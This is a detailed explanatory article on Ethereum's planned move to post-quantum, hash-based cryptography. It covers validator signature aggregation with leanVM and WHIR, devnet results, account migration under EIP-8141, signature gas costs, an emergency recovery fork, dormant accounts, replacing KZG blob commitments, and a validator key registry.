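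Nodes don't have the correct list to compare against, but the rules of the computation can be written as equations between curves. If any step breaks a rule, the two sides of an equation are different curves, which meet at only a small share of the possible points. A node that compares the two sides at one random point will almost certainly detect the error.

WHIR checks that the hashed list is close to a single curve and that the prover gives the right value at the random point. The prover uses random numbers to combine the list into a shorter one, answers a few checks that the two lists match, and repeats this until the remaining list is short enough to send in full. Each new list holds less data relative to its length than the last, so it needs fewer checks. The WHIR paper reports that a proof can be checked in a few hundred microseconds, compared with several milliseconds for similar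 protocols. This speed is especially useful for merging, because leanVM has to prove that the check was done correctly.

In the example, two of the eight numbers are original data, so the "rate" is 1/4. A lower rate means more work for the prover but fewer checks and a smaller proof. leanEthereum's page about the software, *leanVM*, gives these results for 1,550 signatures on an Apple M4 Max laptop. They date from June 2026 or earlier, when leanVM still used Poseidon.

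| Rate | With proven security | If a mathematical conjecture holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,426 signatures a second, 327 KiB proof | 1,481 signatures a second, 171 KiB proof |
| 1/4 | 1,027 signatures a second, 220 KiB proof | 1,049 signatures a second, 122 KiB proof |

The conjecture concerns how well a false list can imitate a valid one. Mathematicians have proved that, at a rate of 1/4, a random check catches a bad list about half the time. If the conjecture is true, a check catches one about three quarters of the time. The prover would then have to answer about 64 checks instead of 128 to limit a cheater's chance of success to 1 in 2¹²⁸, so the proofs in the last column are little more than half the size.

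In November 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest form of the conjecture. Weaker forms may still be true, but Ethereum has little reason to depend on them. Doing without the conjecture reduces speed by less than 4%, and a 327 KiB proof is still much smaller than 1,550 signatures, which take up about 2 megabytes.

The remaining assumption is that the hash function is strong, and the merged proofs require stronger properties of it than the signatures do. Collisions in Keccak-256 would probably not let an attacker forge a leanXMSS signature, but a dishonest prover might use them to commit to one record and then reveal parts of another after seeing which positions the node will check. The proof for a slot would then no longer guarantee that validators had signed anything.

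### How long the proving would take

With the devnet settings, checking a signature takes 122 hashes on the chains and 32 on the path through a tree of 2³² keys. Hashing the message and the ends of the chains adds about a dozen runs of Keccak-f, which brings the total close to Ivezic's estimate of 160. At the 500,000 runs a second that Danga reports for leanVM, one machine could prove about 3,100 signatures a second. It would need 3.2 seconds for 10,000 signatures and 9 seconds for the 28,000 in a slot.

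That is too slow for one machine. Under today's schedule, validators vote by the fourth second of a slot and aggregators publish the combined votes at the eighth, which leaves about four seconds for proving and merging. Splitting the validators into committees lets several machines work at once, but their proofs then have to be merged. The next table assumes that the machines merge proofs in pairs and that each round takes half a second. This is roughly in line with LambdaClass' test, where merging up to eight proofs took 1.3 seconds on average.

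| Committees per slot | Votes in each | Signatures each aggregator receives | Time to prove them | Rounds of merging | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 36 MB | 9.0 seconds | 0 | 9.0 seconds |
| 4 | 7,000 | 9.1 MB | 2.2 seconds | 2 | 3.2 seconds |
| 16 | 1,750 | 2.3 MB | 0.6 seconds | 4 | 2.6 seconds |
| 64 | 438 | 0.6 MB | 0.1 seconds | 6 | 3.1 seconds |

On these assumptions, Ethereum could use anywhere from 4 to 64 committees. But the estimate leaves out the time it takes to send signatures and proofs across the network, and real machines may be much slower than the benchmark. LambdaClass' aggregators took up to 0.42 seconds for 128 signatures, or about 300 a second, whereas a laptop could prove more than 1,400 a second in larger batches. If proving took five times as long as in the table, 16 committees would need 4.8 seconds and miss the deadline, while 64 would need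 3.7 seconds.

The number of votes could also fall without new cryptography. Since May 2025, one validator has been able to hold up to 2,048 ETH, as much as 64 validators with the minimum deposit. Large operators that merged their validators would send far fewer signatures, but almost 900,000 validators remained in August 2026.

### What the test networks have measured

The first devnets for this work ran a simplified version of Ethereum's consensus, mostly on newly written clients. *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #30, March 11, 2026* (2026), the agenda of a developer call, shows that the devnets added features one at a time. Devnet-0 tested whether the clients could work together, and devnet-1 added hash-based signatures. Devnet-2 combined signatures into proofs, devnet-3 moved that work to separate aggregators, and devnet-4 added recursion.

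Progress was uneven. On devnet-1, six clients finalised blocks together, but they often stopped finalising within hours or days of a restart, according to *lean devnet 1 retrospective*. Devnet-2 aimed for only 400 validators because the software could then combine only about 400 signatures a second, according to LambdaClass' *Ethlambda*. In late April, the developers restarted devnet-4 with two subnets. The clients kept adding new blocks, but the network stopped finalising after slot 110 and both copies of one client crashed, according to *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #37, April 29, 2026* (2026).

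By August, LambdaClass was running 1,024 validators on 32 servers, all using LambdaClass's own client, ethlambda. The validators formed eight subnets of 128. The network finalised blocks throughout the test, and 95% of the committees' proofs arrived on time in the first round of proving.

Later steps were too slow. Each four-second slot had five 0.8-second intervals for different tasks. Merging the committees' proofs took 1.3 seconds on average, and building a block took 2.5. Almost all of the building time went on combining proofs about different votes, because validators do not all vote for the same thing.

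Only 5% of blocks arrived on time. When a block is late, validators vote for the block before it, and the next proposer may build on that earlier block and discard the late one. The network discarded 11% of its blocks this way. The chance of being discarded was 3% for a block that just missed its interval and 80% for one that was a full slot late.

Slow merging also delayed finality. Proposers often had to use a single committee's proof because the merged proof was not ready, so it took about 11 slots to collect enough votes for a checkpoint that should have needed two or three. Blocks became final after about 24 slots, or a little over a minute and a half. That is much quicker than on the live network, but the slots were shorter and there were far fewer validators.

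The Foundation's figure of 500,000 hashes a second mainly describes how fast leanVM can check signatures, which already worked. Merging involves checking proofs, which also takes arithmetic other than hashing, so a faster hash function may not speed up merging by the same amount. LambdaClass expects most of its numbers to change with the new leanVM, which uses arithmetic based on 0 and 1.

Its developers also have ideas that don't depend on faster proofs. Some votes are known well before a proposer has to publish a block, so an aggregator could merge those early. Aggregators could also merge proofs while doing their other work. Leaving the proposer's own signature out of the block's proof would bring a smaller gain, and is practical because a separate 1.3-kilobyte signature adds little next to a 220-kilobyte proof.

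### The devnet planned for December

A second series of devnets, which shares some names with the first, uses the clients that run Ethereum today. ethPandaOps, the Foundation team that operates many of Ethereum's test networks, planned to launch its pq-devnet-2 on 8 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ethPandaOps Sets Dec. 8 Target for 65,536-Validator Ethereum Devnet* (2026). The network was to have 65,536 validators on 182 nodes, up from 10,000 validators on 20 nodes in the previous one. As of 3 December, the developers still had to work on compatibility, measurement and the committee settings.

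Eight consensus clients were due to take part: Lighthouse, Prysm, Nimbus, Teku, Lodestar, Grandine and two newcomers, ethlambda and Silver. The developers planned to collect measurements from all eight, after measuring only Lighthouse on the earlier network. This matters because a delay in one client can make blocks late for everyone.

The main experiment reduces the number of committees in a slot from 16 to one, while increasing their size from 128 validators to 2,048. Fewer committees mean less merging but more for each aggregator to prove. A single committee needs no merging, but the aggregator has to receive and prove about 2.7 megabytes of signatures. Each setting runs for eight epochs, and the full cycle of 40 takes a little over four hours if epochs last as long as they do today. The developers also planned two more launches to test other ways of passing messages. In one, a node first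 announces what it has and sends it only to nodes that ask, which avoids sending the same data twice but adds a delay.

The devnet also has to replace BLS in the lottery that picks block proposers. Today, each proposer contributes randomness by signing a fixed message with BLS. Each key and message has only one valid signature, so the proposer cannot pick a favourable result. With leanXMSS, a proposer could make many valid signatures for the same message and publish the most favourable one. pq-devnet-2 therefore uses a hash-based verifiable random function, which gives one unpredictable result for each key and slot, with evidence that the result is correct. *RANDAO Breaks at L*, a post on the Ethereum researchers' forum, proposes supplying that evidence as a separate WHIR proof in each block. Nodes would check the proof immediately, before processing the rest of the block's randomness.

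Even at full size, the devnet would have about 7% of the live network's validators, and about 2,000 votes a slot instead of 28,000. Every node would use the same execution client, Geth. Of the 182 nodes, 127 would be "supernodes", 30 large and 25 small, so the results may not show how the upgrade would work for people with modest machines. A devnet also has no money at stake and no attackers. Good results would justify a larger test, but couldn't show that the live network was ready.

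### Who would make the proofs

Any validator can combine BLS signatures, because adding points on a curve takes little computation. Ethereum picks aggregators from each committee at random and doesn't pay them extra. Making SNARKs takes a much more powerful machine, so *EIP-8292*, a draft submitted by the developer anshalshukla, proposes a separate role for nodes that volunteer to make them. Other validators would only have to check the results.

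The proposal warns that proving could become concentrated among operators with stronger hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026). If the proof system is sound, those operators could not forge votes, because every node checks their proofs. But they could leave votes out, either deliberately or because their machines failed. Validators whose votes were left out would lose rewards, and Ethereum would stop finalising blocks if more than a third of the votes went missing.

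Concentration has led to exclusion on Ethereum before. A few specialised companies assemble most of its blocks. In late 2022, after the US government had sanctioned Tornado Cash, most new blocks passed through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Other operators still included those transactions, so they got through, but more slowly. Other aggregators could protect votes in the same way. If one aggregator leaves out part of a committee, any other with the signatures can prove the missing votes, so one honest and capable machine per committee would be enough to protect them.

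How hard it is to find an aggregator depends largely on the size of the committees. At the speed leanEthereum measured in June, a high-end laptop, which many enthusiasts own, could prove the votes of a 438-member committee in about 0.3 seconds. If all 28,000 votes were in a single committee, the same laptop would take about 20 seconds, which would leave the job to operators with much more computing power. Smaller committees therefore make it easier for ordinary people to do the proving, but they require more merging, the step that caused so much trouble in LambdaClass' test. Pay could matter too, because if aggregators earn nothing, the most likely buyers of the hardware are large staking companies that want to protect their own rewards.

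Validators who only vote would have much less to do. A home machine could follow one committee of 438 validators, whose signatures would use about 0.4 megabits per second of bandwidth, and check a short proof in each block.

Proposing a block is harder. LambdaClass' proposers needed 2.5 seconds on dedicated servers, and a slower home computer would publish later and lose more of its blocks. Sending a 220-kilobyte proof to eight neighbours at 25 megabits a second would add more than half a second. *EIP-8292* would help by moving the compute-heavy proving from proposers to aggregators, though home validators would then depend on those aggregators whenever they proposed a block. With 900,000 validators, each proposes about three blocks a year, so a home validator could lose a whole year's proposals to a few late proofs.

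## Moving user accounts and data blobs to hash-based cryptography

Validators can all change their signatures in one hard fork, because they already have to update their software regularly and soon lose money if they don't. Ordinary accounts belong to millions of people, some of whom have lost their keys or died, and nobody can choose a new key for them. The plan lets each account switch when its owner is ready, as The Defiant reported in June. Moving blobs requires nothing from users, but researchers haven't decided what will replace the KZG commitments that blobs use.

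### What an unused address hides

An account that has only received ether has revealed a hash of its public key but not the key itself, so an attacker who could break elliptic-curve cryptography would have no public key to attack. Finding a private key that produces the same address would instead take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, or 2⁸⁰ steps with Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer. According to a reply in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a thread on the Ethereum researchers' forum, even 2⁸⁰ steps would be infeasible because each quantum step would be slow.

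The first payment from an account permanently ends this protection, because its signature reveals the public key. After that, only the elliptic curve protects whatever the account holds or later receives. The key may already be public even if the account has never sent a payment on Ethereum, because its owner may have signed a message to log in to a website or used the same address on a rollup.

Even an owner who empties a fresh account in one payment exposes the key while the payment waits to enter a block. Google's researchers expected a quantum attack to take minutes, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so most payments would probably get through first, but a payment with too low a fee might wait for hours. *Achieving Quantum Safety Through Ephemeral Key Pairs and Account Abstraction* describes an account that used a new ECDSA key for every payment. Reviewers liked the idea but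 were reluctant to recommend it because of the exposure during this wait, and its designers switched to hash-based keys.

Ordinary holders who took Drake's October warning seriously could do little except move their savings to an unused address. That delays the problem, but they will eventually need another kind of signature to spend the money safely.

### How an account would choose its own signature check

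Ethereum's clients currently require an ECDSA signature on every transaction. *EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new transaction type, the frame transaction, which would let an account's own code determine what counts as a valid signature.

A frame transaction consists of up to 64 steps, called frames. If Alice wants to send Bob 1 ETH, the first frame runs the code in her account. The code checks her signature by whatever method she has chosen and, if the signature is valid, approves the payment and the fee. The second frame sends the ether. If the check fails, the whole transaction is invalid. Alice's signature covers both frames, so nobody can replace Bob's address with their own.

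This only helps if Alice's account has code. Ordinary accounts could send frame transactions too, but their default check still requires ECDSA. Since May 2025, an ordinary account has been able to use a contract's code, but its old key can still sign ordinary transactions, so a forger could bypass the new check.

Under the November draft, an ordinary account can't change its key and keep its address, so Alice would have to open a new account. Her wallet would create a hash-based key and set up a contract that recognises it, and she would move her ether and tokens there. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* tells users that they won't have to migrate each asset individually, but that depends on their accounts keeping the same address. Frame transactions make the move easier, because Alice could transfer dozens of tokens in one transaction that either succeeds completely or changes nothing.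 Somebody else could pay the fee if her old account held no ether.

She would also have to deal with anything a simple transfer can't move, such as locked deposits or the right to manage a contract. People who still have her old address might keep sending money to it.

Alice would not strictly need to wait for a hard fork. A contract can already hold her ether and check a hash-based signature, as long as another account submits the transaction. That account would still use ECDSA, but anyone who forged its signature could take only the money set aside for fees. Alice would also need wallet software, and in early December no live wallet supported leanSPHINCS, the hash-based scheme planned for accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Quantum-Resistant Account Plan Needs Compatible Wallets*.

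According to Four Pillars, developers agreed in March 2026 to consider EIP-8141 for the Hegotá fork, but did not make it a "headliner", a proposal the fork cannot launch without. By September they had scheduled it for the fork. The first devnet was due to start on 24 September with the clients Geth, Nethermind and Reth, according to the *frames-devnet-0 spec*. At the end of November, the proposal was still a draft.

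Daodu (2026), in *Ethereum's EIP-8141 Would Let You Pay Gas Fees in Stablecoins*, counted two proposals competing with EIP-8141 for the same place in the fork. Another design, which *Frame Transactions vs. SchemedTransactions for Post-Quantum Ethereum* promotes, supports a fixed set of three signature types, including the lattice scheme Falcon. A fixed set is simpler for clients to check, but adding to it would take another protocol change. One critic in the discussion also pointed out that the design gave contracts no standard way to check signatures from accounts that use it.

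The rest of Hegotá was also unsettled. Ethlabs' pqai27 proposal would drop shorter slots from the fork and reconsider FOCIL, an anti-censorship measure, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026).

### What a hash-based signature would cost

*SPHINCS minus* presents contracts that can check a hash-based signature on Ethereum as it is now for about 150,000 gas. That is more than 50 times the 2,800 gas that EIP-8141 charges to check an ECDSA signature. The next table gives the figures for several versions, and its last column estimates the gas for a complete payment under the November draft.

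| Signature | Size | Hashes to create a key and sign once | Gas to check | Gas for a whole payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 65 bytes | None needed for a key | 2,800 | 26,000 |
| SPHINCS- with fast signing (C12) | 6,512 bytes | 37,000 | 276,000 | 436,000 |
| SPHINCS- with small signatures (C13) | 3,704 bytes | 4.3 million | 127,000 | 256,000 |
| NIST's draft version, with SHA2-256 | 3,856 bytes | 1.07 billion | 142,000 | 266,000 |
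| The same version, with Keccak-256 | 3,856 bytes | 1.07 billion | 94,000 | 266,000 |

A payment with the smallest of these signatures would cost about ten times as much as one with ECDSA. At the prices Basis Desk displayed on 23 November (0.49 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, and $1,715 per ether), the fee would be about 22 cents instead of 2. Most people could afford that on a quiet day. Block space is the bigger problem, since a block with room for 1,000 ordinary payments would hold only about 100 of these.

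Most of the cost comes from the size of the signature. The draft sets a minimum charge of 64 gas per byte of data, and for every hash-based scheme in the table, the total data charge exceeds the cost of computation. The designers of SPHINCS- had assumed that removing a byte would save only 16 gas, so they accepted larger signatures in return for less hashing. At the higher price, smaller signatures that need more hashing might be cheaper.

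The draft also limits how much work a node should do to check a transaction before passing it on. This prevents an attacker from flooding the network with transactions that fail only after a long check and never pay a fee. The limit is 100,000 gas, and of the hash-based schemes in the table, only the Keccak-256 version of NIST's draft scheme is below it. Transactions that use the other schemes would have to go directly to whoever builds the next block. Client teams could raise the limit without a hard fork because it is a policy for nodes, not a condition for valid blocks.

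Wallet hardware is also a constraint. The chip in a Ledger Nano S+, a small device for storing keys, took 47.5 seconds to sign with C12 and six and a half minutes with another version, C11. The designers say that a related scheme, JARDIN, cuts the signing time to 3 seconds.

NIST's draft version saves space by limiting each key to 2²⁴ signatures, about 17 million. Each signature is less than half the size of the smallest in the 2024 standard. Within the SPHINCS- family, adding eight levels to the trees gives a key 256 times as many places to sign. Each signature grows by only 128 bytes and takes about 1,600 more gas to check, but the wallet has to do up to 16 times as much work on its trees. A limit of 2²⁰ signatures is ample for a person, but an exchange signing every 12 seconds would reach it in 146 days and need to change its key before then.

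The designers also supply a formal proof, written in the proof language Lean 4, of the contracts that check the signatures. A mistake in such a contract could let a forger empty every account that used it. The proof doesn't cover the wallet software that creates signatures, where a bad source of random numbers could still expose the key.

A much cheaper method would merge users' signatures into one proof per block, as Ethereum plans to do for validators' votes. *EIP-8288* (Buterin and Coratger, 2026) proposes replacing each signature in the block with a 96-byte statement that names the scheme, the message and the public key. Each signature would cost 3,000 gas, so a payment would cost roughly as much as it does with ECDSA. Nodes would merge the signatures of waiting transactions about once a second, and a block without a valid proof for all its statements would be invalid.

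In June, the designers of SPHINCS- still expected leanSPHINCS to need a hash function that was easier to prove than Keccak-256. The Foundation's November recommendation, which Danga reported, changed that. EconoTimes puts leanSPHINCS signatures with Keccak at roughly 7,740 bytes. Including one directly in a block would push a payment above 500,000 gas. The scheme therefore makes sense mainly if signatures can be merged, which depends on both EIP-8141 and the proving software.

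### A recovery plan for an emergency

Thieves might start emptying accounts before most owners have moved. Buterin's *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (2024) proposes a way to recover, based on how wallets create keys. Most wallets start from a secret seed, which the owner usually writes down as 12 or 24 words, and hash it repeatedly to get the private key. A thief who broke the curve could compute the private key but would have to reverse a hash function to find the seed, so knowing the seed would still distinguish the owner from the thief.

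In Buterin's plan, Ethereum would return to the last block before large-scale theft began and stop accepting ordinary ECDSA transactions. Each owner would then submit a STARK proving that they know a secret that hashes to their address's private key, without revealing the secret or the key. They would also specify in the proof a new signature check for the account to use from then on. Unlike users who move under EIP-8141, they would keep the same address and everything in it. These proofs are large, so a service could merge many of them into one without learning anyone's secret.

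The plan would work just as well against a mathematical attack on ordinary computers, since it relies only on hash functions.

One commenter objected that nobody could tell a thief from the real owner once forgery was possible. That makes it hard to decide which past payments to undo, but it doesn't affect money still in the accounts, because the thief cannot produce a proof of the seed. A careful thief could rob a few accounts at a time, and the victims might assume that somebody had tricked them out of their keys. By the time anyone recognised the attack, returning to an earlier block would cancel weeks of genuine payments, including transfers of ether that people had already sold for dollars. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* also lists rollback among the drawbacks of repairing forged signatures.

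Some owners couldn't produce one either. A few programs pick private keys directly at random, and some companies split a key among several machines so it never exists in one place. Buterin expected few users to lose money, but didn't say how many keys have no seed.

Fraudsters could also exploit the recovery by setting up fake sites that ask frightened people for their seed words. Developers could reduce this risk by building the proof into well-known wallets in advance. Buterin thought work on the necessary software could begin immediately. If client teams waited for the emergency, they would have to write and test the software while thieves were emptying accounts.

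### Accounts whose owners never move

The Ethereum Foundation estimates that about 0.1% of funds are both dormant and exposed to a quantum attack, according to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*. If that means 0.1% of all ether, it is about 120,000 ETH, worth roughly $200 million in late November. The estimate depends on how long an account must be idle to count as dormant, since observers can't tell whether the owner has lost the key or is just saving. The community had not agreed on what to do about these accounts.

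| Choice | Owner returns with the seed | Owner returns with only the private key | Somebody breaks the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the accounts open | Has the money unless a thief came first | Has the money unless a thief came first | Can take the money |
| Freeze them permanently | Loses the money | Loses the money | Gets nothing |
| Freeze them but accept proofs of the seed | Recovers the money | Loses the money | Gets nothing |

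People who favour freezing can argue that whoever breaks the curve, perhaps a criminal group or a hostile government, would otherwise get the money. A sudden sale of that much stolen ether could also lower its price for everyone else.

But many people hold ether precisely because no authority can block their account. If developers and operators froze accounts for a good reason, courts and governments might press them to do it for other reasons. The fork after the DAO theft split the network, even though it concerned only one contract. Some owners also have good reasons for being inactive, such as illness or imprisonment, and others may have died and left a key that their heirs have not yet found.

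Once theft becomes a serious possibility, a freeze with recovery is better than an open account for an owner who has the seed. It is never better for an owner who has only the private key, because at best it replaces a theft with a frozen balance. The case for freezing therefore depends on most owners having their seeds and on good evidence that an attack is near. Freezing years too early would certainly take money from some people to prevent a theft that may never happen. The most defensible course is probably to prepare the recovery method, give long notice, and freeze only when there is strong evidence of a practical attack.

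Accounts that have never sent a payment could stay open for longer, though the protocol can't detect whether an owner has revealed the key somewhere else. Developers can't put off the decision indefinitely, because if Ethereum eventually phases out ECDSA, as a reply in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* expects, every account that still depends on it will be frozen unless developers provide another means of access.

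### Contracts, shared wallets and staking pools

Moving to a new account doesn't protect money that Alice keeps in other people's contracts. Some contracts have an administrator who can replace their code. If the administrator uses an ordinary account, someone who forges the administrator's signature could install new code and take everyone's deposits, so administrators should be among the first to move. Applications that use BN254 also have to replace their proofs.

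Many contracts check ECDSA signatures themselves. Some tokens let an owner approve a payment by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. Such a contract would reject Alice's hash-based signature unless it supported ERC-1271, an existing standard that lets a contract call her account to check the signature. Contracts that lack this support and can't be changed will never accept hash-based signatures.

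A multisignature wallet is a contract that releases money only when enough of its owners sign. If it needs three signatures out of five, at least three owners have to switch to hash-based keys. Otherwise, a forger could sign for three who hadn't switched. The wallet's code also has to be able to check the new signatures. Three signatures of the smallest type in the table take up 11,112 bytes, and the minimum data charge alone would be about 711,000 gas. Buterin and Coratger's proposal would charge 9,000 gas for all three with merging. It limits each waiting transaction to 16 such signatures, which is enough for most shared wallets.

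Moving to hash-based signatures is harder for companies that split one ECDSA key among several machines. The machines sign jointly using the arithmetic of elliptic curves, and hash functions have no similar structure. The companies could instead use a contract that checks a separate signature from each machine, or run a much slower joint computation. Staking pools that divide a validator's BLS key among several operators have the same problem.

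Pools also have to protect the address that receives a validator's ether when it stops validating. Under current rules, an owner can't change this address after setting it. If the address is an ordinary account, it is safest to withdraw the validator's ether and deposit it again with a new address, which can take weeks when many validators leave at once. If it is a contract, the pool may only have to replace the keys that control it.

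### What has to replace KZG commitments

A KZG commitment fixes the contents of a blob in 48 bytes, and a 48-byte proof shows that a given piece belongs to the blob. A Merkle tree of hashes can do both, but its proofs are larger. KZG also guarantees that the spare data added to each blob is correct, which a Merkle tree alone does not.

Ethereum needs spare data because most nodes download only samples. PeerDAS doubles each blob by adding values computed from the original, then cuts the result into 128 pieces, any 64 of which are enough to rebuild the blob. For example, if a blob contained the numbers 3 and 5, extending them along a straight line would add 7 and 9, and any two of the four numbers would be enough to calculate the other two.

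Suppose a cheater publishes 3, 5, 7 and 10. A Merkle tree can commit to these numbers, and every sample will match its root. But somebody who receives the first two numbers will recover the blob as 3 and 5, while somebody who receives the last two will recover it as 1 and 4. Users of a rollup could then disagree about their balances. A KZG commitment prevents this because it commits to one line, so no valid proof exists for the 10.

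A hash-based design therefore needs a further proof that all the pieces lie on the same curve. The reply in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* calls this "STARKed Merkelized erasure coded blobs". WHIR, the protocol in leanVM, does a very similar test, but it shows only that a list is close to a single curve, so designers would still have to deal with the few pieces that might be wrong.

The extra data for each piece would be modest. Its Merkle path takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes, compared with 48 bytes for a KZG proof. A piece holds 2,048 bytes, so the overhead would rise from about 2% to 11%.

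The proof of correct spare data is a bigger burden. Buterin and Coratger put a typical hash-based proof at 128 to 512 kilobytes, while a blob is 131 kilobytes. A separate proof for each blob would roughly double the data or more, so one proof for the whole block makes more sense. With 14 blobs in a block, a 220 KiB proof like those from leanVM would add about 12% to the total. But each node would need the entire proof, which would nearly double the roughly 229 kilobytes of blob data downloaded by a node that samples the minimum of eight pieces from each blob.

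Proving the hashes should not take long. Keccak-256 needs 16 runs of Keccak-f for each piece and 127 more to build each blob's tree. That is about 30,000 runs for 14 blobs, which would take 0.06 seconds at the speed Danga reports for leanVM. The time needed to prove that the spare data is correct depends on the design, and may also depend on changing the numbers inside blobs. These now suit the arithmetic of BLS12-381 rather than the arithmetic of 0 and 1 that the new proof systems use. If those numbers changed, rollups would have to pack their data differently.

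Replacing the KZG commitments used for blobs is the least settled part of the upgrade. In mid-2026, researchers were still studying both STARK-based and lattice-based replacements. The November plan specifies hash functions but leaves undecided the encoding, the type of proof and who produces it. The Foundation's list of milestones puts safe blob commitments in the last group, and the November draft of EIP-8141 still requires KZG for blobs.

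Rollups will need new contracts too. Many use a KZG proof to show that the data in a blob matches the data their own proof describes, so Ethereum may have to accept both KZG and hash-based commitments while rollups adapt.

Old blobs are easier to deal with than old accounts because nodes soon delete the blobs. Private archives keep copies for longer, and anyone who rebuilds a rollup's history from an archive relies on the old KZG commitments to check the data. If KZG failed, a dishonest archive could supply altered data that still matched those commitments. Archives can guard against this by publishing ordinary hashes of their blobs on Ethereum while KZG is still secure.

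## Why the upgrade is called harder than the 2022 Merge, and when it could be done

Validators' votes, user accounts and blobs all have to change while Ethereum keeps running. The nearest precedent is the Merge, which replaced mining with staking in September 2022. BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum Foundation's PQ Team and the M Question*, by someone who says they were involved in the Merge, calls the new migration harder. It does require more work, but the Merge was riskier in one respect, because everything changed at a single moment.

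### What the Merge changed and what it left alone

Before the Merge, miners competed to add blocks by solving puzzles, which used a great deal of electricity. Afterwards, validators proposed and voted on blocks instead, and Ethereum's energy use fell by more than 99.9%. Developers had discussed such a change since before the network launched in 2015, and they missed several target dates for it.

On 1 December 2020, Ethereum's developers started a separate chain, the Beacon Chain. Its validators locked up real ether and voted with BLS signatures, but no payments depended on the chain for more than 21 months.

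The developers also rehearsed the switch. On Kintsugi, a test network launched in December 2021, a deliberately faulty block made the clients disagree. From April 2022, developers ran "shadow forks" of the main network, copies that went through the Merge while the original ran as usual. Three public test networks made the switch between June and August. The live network followed on 15 September and finalised blocks without interruption.

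Ordinary users did not have to do anything for the Merge. They kept their accounts, balances and wallets, and continued to sign payments with ECDSA. Validators had to run an execution client alongside their consensus client, and miners lost their income from Ethereum. Developers postponed features that the switch did not need, so validators could not withdraw their deposits until April 2023.

### Where the comparison holds

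| | The Merge | The post-quantum, post-AI upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Ethereum affected | Mainly how the network agrees on blocks | Validators' votes, user accounts and blobs |
| New cryptography | BLS signatures, tested on the Beacon Chain from 2020 | Hash-based signatures for validators and users, proofs that merge them, and new blob commitments |
| What users must do | Nothing | Adopt a new signature and, under the November draft, move to a new account |
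| What validators must do | Run a second client | Create and register a new key, and change their signing software |
| Outside tools | Mining equipment became useless for Ethereum, but wallets kept working | Tools that make or check ECDSA or BLS signatures need changes |
| Chance to rehearse | A live chain without payments, shadow forks and three public test networks | Devnets so far, with larger tests to come |

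Ethereum's developers do not control some of the outside tools. A rotating group of 512 validators signs each block with BLS so that small programs can follow Ethereum without checking everything. Some bridges, which move assets between blockchains, check these signatures in contracts on other chains. If Ethereum stops producing the signatures, somebody has to update each of those contracts, and a hash-based proof may cost much more to check there.

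Developers will also learn less from rehearsals than they did for the Merge. They can use a shadow fork to test how clients handle larger signatures and slower proofs, but not whether thousands of operators will create their keys correctly or millions of people will move their money in time.

The comparison understates how hard the Merge was in two ways. BLS signatures were new to Ethereum in 2020, so the move to staking needed new cryptography too. The Merge also changed the source of every block at once and would have been hard to reverse. Developers can spread the new upgrade over several forks, so a problem with blobs, for example, need not delay new signatures for accounts. They can also keep the old signatures working for a while.

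The biggest difference may be what a delay could do. Developers could postpone the Merge when a test went badly, and the result was more electricity use and some impatience. If somebody finds a practical attack on elliptic curves, postponing this upgrade could cost people their money. But developers now have AI tools for writing and checking code that they lacked in 2022.

### Registering new keys before using them

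The closest equivalent to the Beacon Chain's long trial is a registry of validators' new keys, which Drake and four co-authors describe in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*. Many operators keep their most valuable secrets offline. To create a new key, they have to take those secrets out of storage, run unfamiliar software and make a new backup. A registry would let them do this without rushing, while BLS signatures still secured the votes.

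Suppose Alice runs a validator. She creates a leanXMSS key on an offline computer and sends the network its public part with two signatures. The first, from the address that will receive her ether when she stops validating, proves that the validator is hers. (Older validators without such an address would sign with their BLS key.) The second, made with the new key, proves that the key works. Without that test, she might not discover a faulty key until Ethereum began using it years later.

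Alice still uses an elliptic-curve signature to prove that she owns her validator. If forging these signatures became practical before she registered, a forger could claim her validator first, and the network would have no way to identify the real owner. So registration has to be finished before a practical attack appears, even if the software that will use the keys is not ready. This is a strong reason to launch the registry as early as possible.

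The proposal suggests limiting registrations to 16 per block to avoid overloading nodes. At that rate, 900,000 validators could register in just under eight days if every block were full. Creating the keys could take large operators longer. At three hours per key, an operator with 10,000 validators would need 25 days on 50 computers. Keys with shorter lives would be faster to create. The planned keys last about 1,632 years, and one that lasted six years would need 1/256 of the hashing, which would take less than a minute on the same computer.

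Some validators will still put off registering. Since April 2023, validators have been able to replace an older BLS-based withdrawal key with an ordinary address, but some old keys were still in place more than three years later, when the Ethereum Foundation was supporting a proposal to start phasing them out. The registry's designers therefore suggest rewards for registering early, followed by penalties or forced exits for validators who never register.

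Forced exits would have to start well before the switch because the protocol limits how quickly ether can leave. At the current limit of 256 ETH per epoch, validators with 3 million ETH would need about 52 days to exit. If validators with more than a third of the stake still had no usable key at the switch, blocks would stop becoming final.

Commenters on the proposal pointed out some gaps. A withdrawal address may be a smart contract, which has no private key and cannot sign a registration. One suggested letting the contract submit a request instead, as contracts already do to withdraw a validator's ether. Another noted that a stolen key would keep working until it ran out of one-time keys, so owners need a way to cancel it. A sensible rule from the same discussion would let only whoever controls the withdrawal address cancel or replace a key. Each replacement would have a higher number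 than the last, so that nobody could bring back an old key.

The proposal predates the recommendation of Keccak-256, so it includes the option of having validators register keys for two or three hash functions. A spare key may still be worthwhile, because one built from SHA2-256 would let Ethereum switch quickly if Keccak-256 failed. It would add 52 bytes per validator and some computation.

### The order of the forks

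Under the Foundation's September plan, the registry comes in I*, the second fork after Glamsterdam. (Forks after Hegotá have only letters so far.) The next fork, J*, would bring the minimum protection, which includes leanSPHINCS signatures for accounts, a new way to sample blobs and a post-quantum "heartbeat" to keep the chain going. Full post-quantum votes, which are needed for finality to keep its usual guarantees, would follow in L*. The Foundation was considering moving those votes up to K*, which would delay by one fork the requirement that every block come with a proof of its results.

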